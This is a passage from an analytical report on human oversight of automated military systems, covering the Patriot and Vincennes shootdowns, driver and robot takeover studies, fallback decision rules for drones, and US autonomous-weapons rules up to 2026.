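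Recent experience also gave the crew reason to mistake an airliner for a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times, with 125 of those challenges going to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A crew could reasonably have learned that an aircraft they had to challenge was almost never civilian.

### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

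Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software classified targets by their flight profile and whether they answered an IFF query. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

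Two IFF signals could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado's transponder should have answered an encrypted query, but it had a fault, probably a loss of power. The battery could also have used an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes, perhaps partly because the battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew had limited information about the other aircraft around them.

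The failed transponder is a plain case of missing self-assessment. The RAF had procedures for flying home without IFF, but the aircrew could follow them only if they knew about the fault, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission, so the test result may have stopped being valid within minutes.

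The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and complied with the rules of engagement. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. That is easy to see afterwards, but a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile might not have survived the wait.

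### An order that launched a missile

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting Patriot launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before a launch. Hawley (2017) explained in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

Electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire wanted to prepare for an engagement, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, found no ballistic missile there and hit a US Navy F-18.

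An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley called this hindsight and doubted that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. The standby rule put a person between the software and the missile, but worked only if that person knew which mode the batteries were in.

### What the Army knew before 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, but Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind. Hawley took part in studies of Patriot between the late 1970s and its fielding in 1984, which suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The first instructions to units were not to use it.

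Patriot crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. In Hawley's account, Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent, and it then cut both training and the experience of its crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of trouble if the Army kept to this course. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

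Hawley took part in the dispute he is judging, but other evidence supports him. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. It also described Patriot's operating procedures as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

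The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, with no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Adding the two friendly aircraft it engaged by mistake gives 11 engagements, of which 18% were mistakes. Divided by 41,000 flights, the same two mistakes give a rate of one in 20,500. To show in advance, with 95% confidence, that the rate would be lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,000 independent friendly flights without an error, more than any peacetime trial could have supplied.

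### How much should the operator control?

The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. This was difficult because, as Hawley explained, the automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

Hawley was less confident that people could do the job at all. A general had described the problem to his laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even operators who notice a problem need time to understand the situation before they can intervene sensibly. Hawley argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

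He did not conclude that armies should abandon automation. In a mass missile attack, operators who insisted on approving every step would be overwhelmed, which would be a harmful form of undertrust. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for asking permission to be practical. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

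Hawley preferred long, hands-on training with difficult cases, so that crews would learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. After 2003, Army instructors added incidents like those in Iraq to the training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews were still making similar errors in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script, so training on past incidents had evidently not prepared them well for different ones.

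### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared how the US Army uses Patriot with how the US Navy uses Aegis. It found that the two systems offer almost the same choices.

| What the software does | Name in Aegis | Name in Patriot |
|---|---|---|
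| Tracks an aircraft and leaves its identity to the operator | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels it friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats but leaves firing to the operator | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless an operator stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

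The Army and Navy chose different defaults. Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic engagement mode. The Navy had several trained sailors identify each aircraft, which they could do by hand even while the system was doing it automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues described the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human, and pointed out that both had ended in disaster.

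The contrast is less clear than those labels suggest. Under the same Navy manual, crews were to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it did not give the correct IFF reply and time was short, so a Tornado with a dead transponder might also have been in danger near an American cruiser. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Kahn and colleagues also noted that an operator had confirmed the engagement in some of the Patriot incidents, so the Army's crews were not always just watching.

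They wrote that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, which goes further than the official record. The tapes held the correct altitude and transponder code, but Crowe stated that people had to judge the type of aircraft. A crew that overrules a correct label needs to trust its system more, while a crew that misreads correct data needs clearer displays and someone to check the reading.

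There were too few accidents to tell how much of the difference in outcomes came from each service's habits. The Navy was defending a moving ship in a gunfight, while the Army was defending troops and bases against missiles. A fair comparison would give crews from both services the same simulated aircraft, including some friendly ones with broken transponders.

### Why fighter pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

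Pilots' experience with Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, has been more encouraging. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues studied pilots' trust in the system from flight testing into regular service.

The research began with a 2016 case study of test pilots. Their trust depended heavily on the system not making unnecessary recoveries. It also helped that the automatic manoeuvre resembled what a pilot would have done, and that training let pilots see the system work. Good design had therefore produced some trust before the system saved anyone.

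Ho, Lyons and other researchers then interviewed F-16 pilots in operational units and published their first-year results in 2017. Most accepted the system, and reports of pilots it had saved strengthened their trust. They kept a healthy scepticism, and when something went wrong they tended to blame the hardware instead of the idea behind the system. The pilots did not report that automatic recoveries harmed their reputations in the squadron, which the researchers had thought possible. A less welcome finding was that a display cue warning of an imminent recovery could change how pilots flew, for instance if they began to use it as a guide to how low they could go.

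Lyons and colleagues also found that novice and experienced pilots reported similar trust, but that novices showed more potential for complacency. That difference may matter more over time, because more pilots will never have flown without the system.

The researchers based their judgement that pilots trusted the system appropriately on what pilots told them, and did not count how often pilots switched it off or flew lower because of it. These pilots also had advantages that Patriot crews lacked. The system performs one manoeuvre for one purpose, and a pilot who is awake can tell at once whether a recovery was necessary. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had only a symbol on a screen, and the screen would have looked the same if the symbol had been correct.

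### Boats, drones and targeting software since 2025

There are more news reports than published investigations about newer systems. In August 2025 Reuters described two accidents in US Navy trials of uncrewed boats off California. In one, a boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person familiar with the incidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

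The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen uncrewed boats had rejected their commands and stopped during another Navy exercise in May 2025. Anduril, the defence company whose software ran the boats, replied that such setbacks were typical of weapons development. That is a fair defence of a trial, which is meant to find faults, but the sailors involved had warned in a report of a risk to life, so people were already relying on the boats to behave predictably.

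Uncrewed combat aircraft have had mishaps too, including the YFQ-42 crash of April 2026. In October 2024 a Russian S-70 crashed in Ukraine. A Russian fighter had apparently shot it down because the S-70's operators had lost control of it.

Ukraine's own drones offer the largest body of experience. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of an attack, when a small drone flies low. With terminal guidance, the operator selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and software then steers the drone to it by following the image. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

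An improvement of that size would explain why Ukrainian units want the technology. But such figures do not come from controlled trials, and operators may save the guided drones for clear targets in good weather. The figures also measure only whether the drone hit the target the operator selected, not whether that target was the right one. Once jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot see a mistake or call off the attack.

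The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that in the US campaign against Iran, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, used Anthropic's language model Claude to suggest targets and rank them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff to sift large amounts of data and that people always made the final decisions. US forces reported hitting about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking each target for half an hour would take 500 person-hours, which a large staff could manage, especially if planners had prepared many targets beforehand. Cooper's statement does not establish how much time the reviewers had or how often they rejected a bad suggestion.

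On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that officers had set the coordinates from outdated intelligence about a neighbouring base. The reported findings did not establish that AI had played any part in selecting the school.

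### What never reaches the record

Even official accounts can be badly wrong at first. Crowe initially announced that Flight 655 had been diving, at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's team contradicted him on all three points. The correction was possible only because the ship had kept its tapes. But the tapes were incomplete, since investigators could not extract data from the display system to see what the senior officers had called up on their consoles.

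Secrecy further limits the evidence. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to determine exact causes. Outsiders know still less about the newer systems, for which the main sources are anonymous officials and manufacturers with a commercial interest.

Accidents are also a biased sample, because inquiries follow shootdowns but not cases where a crew recognises an airliner just before firing. Shootdowns alone therefore can't show how often operators catch a machine's errors. Hawley recalled anecdotal reports that Patriot had come close to firing on friendly aircraft in 1991. Since none was shot down, the Army remembered the war as a success and drew confidence from it.

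Harmless errors are more common than disasters, so they are a much better basis for estimating a failure rate. If the hypothetical drone labels a truck as a tank and the patrol notices, someone can record the error in one line of a log. A commander with 20 such entries after 500 labels from real missions would know that the drone had been wrong at least 4% of the time, four times the limit that its tests had supported.

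## What to do when a system leaves its envelope

A commander who learns from a log that a drone is unreliable over wet ground can choose not to fly it the next day, but a patrol that gets a warning while the drone is flying has to choose a fallback within minutes or seconds. Stopping the drone is not always safe, because the patrol may depend on it and the fallback itself can do damage.

### The possible fallbacks

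| Fallback | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a warning | A working link, and a person with time and another source of information | The person is busy, or sees only what the drone sees |
| Narrow the system's authority | Functions that people can switch off separately | The fault also affects the functions left on |
| Hand over to a person | A link, enough time, and a trained person who understands the situation | The person acts too late or makes things worse |
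| Hold | A safe place to wait, and enough fuel or battery | The enemy can reach the place, or the battery runs down |
| Return or abort | Reliable navigation, a safe route and enough battery | The navigation has failed, or the mission cannot wait |
| Shut down | A state that is safe without power or control | The system is in the air, or people depend on its protection |

If only the drone's labels are in doubt, narrowing its authority is usually the best choice. It can stop labelling vehicles and keep sending video, since nothing is wrong with its flying. Fallbacks can also run in sequence. The drone could hold while the operator studies the picture, then return if no instruction arrives before the battery reaches a set level.

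Someone also has to decide when a fallback should end. In a second experiment on self-assessment during a mission, Conlon and colleagues added obstacles to a simulated robot's route and later removed them, or did the reverse, in 100 runs each. The robot's reported confidence fell when the route became harder and rose when it became easier. An operator could therefore use rising confidence to decide when to restore a system's authority, but only if the software can sense that the problem has gone.

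### When stopping is worth its cost

Suppose p is the estimated chance of failure if the system continues, L is the loss from a failure, and C is the cost of stopping. The fallback itself causes the same loss with probability q. Continuing has an expected loss of pL, and stopping has an expected loss of C + qL, so it is better to stop when:

p > C/L + q

Two invented cases show how much the answer depends on the patrol's situation. In both, a failure means the patrol drives into an ambush because the drone labelled a tank as a truck. That loss counts as 100, and q is zero. The first patrol is behind cover and has a clear view through binoculars, so doing without the labels delays it by only a few minutes. C is 2, and the patrol should stop using the labels when the chance of failure exceeds 2%. The second patrol is under fire and can see the road out only through the drone. C is 40, so the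 threshold is 40%.

The same alarm should therefore lead the two patrols to different decisions. The detector in the earlier example flags 90% of vehicles outside the envelope and 5% of those inside, and 5% of use is outside. A flagged label then has about a 20% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one about 1.2%. The first patrol should use only the unflagged labels, while the second should use them all. No detector could change the second patrol's decision, because the drone mislabels only 40% of vehicles even when it is certainly outside its envelope.

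A poor estimate of p matters less when p is far from the threshold. The drone made no mistakes in 59 trials over wet ground, which is consistent with any failure rate up to about 5%. That range is too wide to show which side of the threshold p is on for the first patrol, but more than precise enough for the second.

It is risky to assume that q is zero. One operator interviewed for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of search-and-rescue missions, recalled times when operators lost confidence in the robots' autonomy, took over, and made robots roll over and damaged hardware. An anecdote is not enough to estimate q, but if q were 5%, the two patrols' thresholds would rise to 7% and 45%.

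The earlier online experiment on robots that report their own competence also included a choice of this kind. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) let the 155 participants abort a task or switch between manual and automatic driving. Participants lost five bonus points for a failure and three for an abort, so with no other option, aborting was worthwhile only if the chance of failure exceeded 60%. They lost a tenth of a point per move when driving by hand, a much smaller penalty over a short stretch. Participants who saw the robot's real self-assessment failed less often and aborted more often than those who saw none. The totals do not show how many of those aborts were worth the three-point penalty.

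### Why a missile defence battery has no cheap safe state

A patrol can often manage without labels for ten minutes. Shutting down a missile defence battery during an attack protects friendly aircraft from it, but lets the incoming missiles hit the people and places it was defending.

The cost of holding fire depends on what the target is. Let p be the chance that the target is a friendly aircraft, L the loss from shooting it down, and M the loss if the target is a missile and gets through. C is then (1 − p)M, and holding fire is better when:

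p > M / (L + M)

If a missile strike would be three times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the battery's crew should hold fire only when the target is more than 75% likely to be friendly. A 20% chance of killing a friendly aircrew would be intolerable in peacetime, but by this calculation the battery should still fire. The calculation assumes the interceptor would hit and the battery's crew has no time to learn more.

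Narrowing the battery's authority gives up less protection than shutting it down. The battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles while a person decides whether to fire at aircraft. That works only if the software can tell the two kinds of target apart and the crew knows which mode is on, and Patriot units in Iraq had trouble with both. The danger of holding fire also changes quickly, so an order that is harmless when given may be disastrous an hour later.

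### Handing control to a person

The Defense Science Board called human out-of-the-loop control a major problem throughout the history of automation. The problem arises when an automated process runs into trouble and a person who was doing something else suddenly has to take control. The Board considered it well documented that people cannot switch tasks that quickly and correctly diagnose a complex problem.

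In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had working controls, but French investigators found that they never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

Most measurements of handover come from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds. Takeover times also have a long tail of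 slow responses, so a designer who allows only the average time leaves some drivers with far too little.

Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need to take over improves outcomes up to a point, after which they get worse. Drivers may treat a very early takeover request as a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers proposed predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer.

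These times end with the driver's first conscious movement of the wheel or brake, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings were quicker to look up and press the button that switched modes, but their awareness added little to predictions of how soon they would take conscious control. A drone operator probably needs longer than a driver, who can look through the windscreen.

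Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads in cars whose drivers were supposed to be watching all the time. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

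This evidence is a good reason to keep collision protection on after a person takes control. A drone's terrain monitor should also keep working while an operator flies the drone by hand. The evidence does not prove that the handovers caused the danger. Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and the gap might have closed further if they had done nothing.

Training affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each person could help it once per tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants were experienced. Waiting also does little harm when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but it could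 be fatal when an aircraft is descending towards a hill.

### Self-assessment as a trigger for handover

A robot that reports trouble early gives its supervisor more time to take over. Conlon and colleagues demonstrated this with a real ground robot in a laboratory. In each of ten runs, they put a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, simulated the rest of its task and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the task.

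The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew the box was coming and what the reports meant. The demonstrations therefore show only that the equipment worked, and the researchers acknowledged they still needed full studies with other people. They also suggested that a report of "fair" confidence could prompt a supervisor to watch more closely without taking over.

Software can also change the level of control on its own. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, had 16 people guide a simulated robot through an arena and back. The researchers added noise to the robot's sensors at some points and distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated shapes at others. Their software switched between manual and automatic driving when the robot made too little progress, unless the robot was reversing, because then it was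 probably already backing out of trouble.

| Who could switch control | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Operator or software | 374 seconds |
| Software only | 392 seconds |
| Operator only | 419 seconds |

The operator-only runs took place seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of their slower times. Comparing the other two rows is fairer and suggests that the operators added something to the software's decisions. In a later experiment with a physical robot, operators and software conflicted over control. A pilot and an autopilot that keep overruling each other could be more dangerous than either alone, so designers need to settle in advance whose decision stands.

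### When communications fail

Nobody can take over a drone that has lost its link, so people have to choose its fallback before the flight. Once the link fails, they have only what *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) calls indirect control, which relies on confidence in how the machine will perform, rather than direct control, such as overriding the machine's decision.

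Radio links often drop for a few seconds, so a drone that returned at the first interruption would end many missions needlessly. It can wait instead, as long as it keeps enough battery to get home. If it has 20 minutes of power left and needs 12 to return, it can wait at most eight minutes, and less if the wind is against it. While waiting, it should not begin anything that needs a person's approval.

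The best choice may change during a mission. A reconnaissance drone with no link cannot help the patrol at that moment, so it loses little by returning unless it can record something useful for later. A drone carrying blood to a wounded soldier may do better to continue if the route is clear and someone is waiting. Planners can set a different fallback for each stage of the flight, using the same rule for C, L and q.

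An enemy has a reason to provoke a fallback whenever that is easier than destroying the system. Even a stop that does only 2 units of harm adds up to 60 a day if an enemy can cause 30 of them. Planners should consider how much harm each fallback would do if an opponent triggered it repeatedly. Requiring several independent signs of a problem before a damaging fallback makes it harder to provoke, but also slows the response to a real problem.

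### Should a person or the machine act first?

One position is that a person should decide how to respond every time a system leaves its envelope. A person may know the commander's intent, or recognise that a puddle, rather than a flooded field, set off an alarm. A person can also be held accountable for the decision. A system that has left its envelope may assess its own condition incorrectly and so choose the wrong response.

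An operator has limited time to assess whether a system has left its envelope. If one operator supervises ten drones, each drone reports a possible departure every 20 minutes, and each report takes two minutes to assess, the reports take up all of the operator's time. A tired operator could start approving whatever the software recommends. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's argument, made at international talks on autonomous weapons, that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgement, and that automation can carry out human judgement.

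The opposing view is that the machine should act first when time is short. Auto GCAS is the best evidence for this, because it saved an unconscious pilot. But its single manoeuvre leads to a known safe state, so its success is weak evidence for letting a drone choose among several fallbacks when none is clearly safe.

A reasonable compromise is to let the machine reduce its own authority without asking, for example by withholding labels or holding position, when a competent operator would be too slow to respond in time. Only a person should be able to expand that authority. The Defense Science Board reserved changes to mission parameters and rules of engagement for humans. The compromise doesn't suit the missile battery, because reducing its authority can lead to deaths. Its commander has to decide before the attack which targets it may engage automatically.

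The Board also saw supervision as a way to let a system do more than its designers had planned. In its scheme, a supervisor "in the loop" confirms actions and refuses any outside the designed constraints. A supervisor "on the loop" steps in as needed and may allow actions outside those constraints or outside the intended operational context, to take advantage of new opportunities.

This makes sense for the patrol under fire, which should accept a label with a 20% chance of error because the alternative is worse. But nobody has good test results for such conditions, so the supervisor may have to guess p. Repeated successes could also turn an exception into a habit. A permission should cover one task, expire when it ends, and not override any limit that protects other people, such as the minimum distance from a crewed aircraft.

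### How an event should change the declared envelope

After each departure, the unit should record the conditions, the software version, the warning and the estimated chance of failure. It should also record who or what chose the fallback, how long the choice took and what happened. The most valuable entry is what the vehicle really was, which is often the hardest to find out.

A successful fallback hides part of this evidence, because when the drone withholds a label, nobody learns whether the label would have been wrong. Developers could easily believe that a series of fallbacks had prevented errors when the withheld labels were correct. The software could store these labels where the patrol doesn't see them, so that analysts can check them later.

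One error is not enough to redraw the envelope. A drone with a true failure rate of 1% will make about five mistakes in 500 labels. But three mistakes in 20 labels under the same new camouflage would happen by chance in only about one in 1,000 groups of 20. Analysts who search thousands of groups will find a few such clusters by chance, so they should confirm the pattern with new trials. In the meantime, the approving authority can exclude the suspect conditions, provided that doing without the drone there does little harm.

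Widening the envelope should take more evidence than narrowing it. Suppose supervisors allow the drone to label 20 vehicles over wet ground and it gets them all right. With the earlier 59, that makes 79 clean trials, which support an upper limit of about 4% on the error rate. A limit of 1% would need 220 more clean trials. The 4% figure is too low if supervisors gave permission only when the images looked easy to label.

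Software can help find out what set the difficult cases apart. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed a system that learns from people's feedback during deployment how much autonomy to use in each situation. If it cannot predict when people will step in, it looks for a feature missing from its model, which for the drone might be wet ground.

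The related paper *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) reports that, in simulated tests, a delivery robot and a self-driving car quickly learned the right level of autonomy in almost all situations. It also proves that, under standard assumptions about learning, such a system eventually reaches its true level of competence.

A military unit may not have time for the learning to finish, because new software or new camouflage can change the drone's competence first. The method also depends on good feedback. An operator who approves every label to save time would train the drone to query the operator less often. The software can reasonably propose a change to the declared envelope, but the approving authority should check the proposal against cases where someone has confirmed what the vehicle was.

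## What military rules require

American rules for autonomous weapons set out in detail how officials must test and approve a weapon before fielding it. They have much weaker requirements for warning crews when a weapon in use reaches the limits of its competence. In 2026 the Pentagon began to speed up approvals, which makes those warnings more important.

The main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

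The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the invented reconnaissance drone, even though a patrol that trusts a wrong label from the drone can drive into an ambush. If the army gave the drone a missile that attacked only targets an operator had selected, it would become a semi-autonomous weapon and the testing rules would apply. If the drone could select and attack vehicles without further help once activated, it would be an autonomous weapon and would normally also need the approval of senior officials.

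### Testing and approval before fielding

The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, but the directive specifies no number. An authority could accept 59 trials without an error, which support an error limit of about 5%, or require 299, which would support a lower one. The directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to be set through work that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees.

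Its definition of failure is broad enough to include jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A developer therefore can't call a test successful if the weapon mistakes a decoy for a tank, even though the decoy is an enemy countermeasure. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, so a weapon that avoided them by never firing would not meet it.

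Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

One exemption from senior review covers weapons that a supervising operator uses to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the targets are equipment. The testing rules still apply to these weapons. Patriot and Aegis seem to be typical examples in their missile-defence roles, and both have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. The exemption is understandable because crews have no time to direct each interceptor by hand, but it means that the kind of weapon with the best-documented fatal mistakes does not get this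 review.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. After smaller updates, testers must check that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive does not define "substantially", so an official has to judge whether a weapon approved for dry ground needs another review before it is used on wet ground.

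The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as listed in the legal database AGORA.

### What the directive requires during use

An autonomous weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Software can enforce limits on time and area well, because it needs only a clock and a reliable position to check them. But these limits don't prevent the weapon from hitting the wrong vehicle within the permitted time and area.

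The directive requires the operator's interface to be readily understandable, provide "transparent feedback on system status" and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen showing the battery level, radio link and camera condition could arguably meet the status requirement even if the software mislabelled every truck in view. The directive does not require the weapon to estimate how likely it is to be right.

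It comes closest in the department's ethical principles for AI, which it incorporates. Under these principles, a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people should be able to deactivate one that demonstrates unintended behaviour, although a weapon may already have fired by then.

Before fielding the weapon, officials must also verify that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, input data and use. Such monitoring could reveal over several weeks that an enemy has adopted new camouflage, but it is too slow to help a crew with a minute to decide. Commanders must use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval, which means keeping within its declared envelope, but the crew still has to recognise when the weapon has left that envelope.

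Some evidence suggests that programmes do not always follow the department's guidance on monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and with a sample of only ten, the true share of officials who did not know could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, even if the auditors had chosen the projects at random. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised positions.

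### The 2026 doctrine and the order for a new directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how US forces choose targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read the document, and The Straits Times published their account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

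This would change the operator's job considerably. An operator who has to start each action can do nothing when distracted or unsure, and no attack follows. When software starts the action, a mistaken attack goes ahead unless the operator notices the error and intervenes in time, which the Patriot crews found difficult in 2003.

The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both accounts could be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

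On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after. By early December 2026 no new text had appeared, nor had any report that the department had issued one. The department may have finished an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version, and its replacement may keep, weaken or strengthen any of the requirements above.

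The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive turned the definition of robustness into a test requirement, developers would have to measure the failure rate outside the declared envelope, which ordinary acceptance tests don't measure. The memorandum also called for standard test methods within 120 days.

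Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Other papers focus on the directive's definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. If the invented drone's labels feed a chain that ends in a strike, a broader definition could bring the drone under the directive even though it carries no weapon.

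### Reusing approvals for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, officials must use existing documentation when another part of the government has already cleared a component, configuration, use case or test result. The memorandum also bars the services from reviewing a system's safety twice for the same use case, unless an important change has made it more dangerous. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while others complete the longer-term paperwork.

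Reusing test results is sensible when the equipment, surroundings and threat are the same. A second unit learns little by repeating 299 trials without a failure on an identical system, and testing it in new conditions may be more useful. But deciding what counts as the same use case is difficult. A weapon that shoots down drones over an empty desert may drop wreckage on people if a unit uses it beside a city, even though the equipment and the type of target haven't changed.

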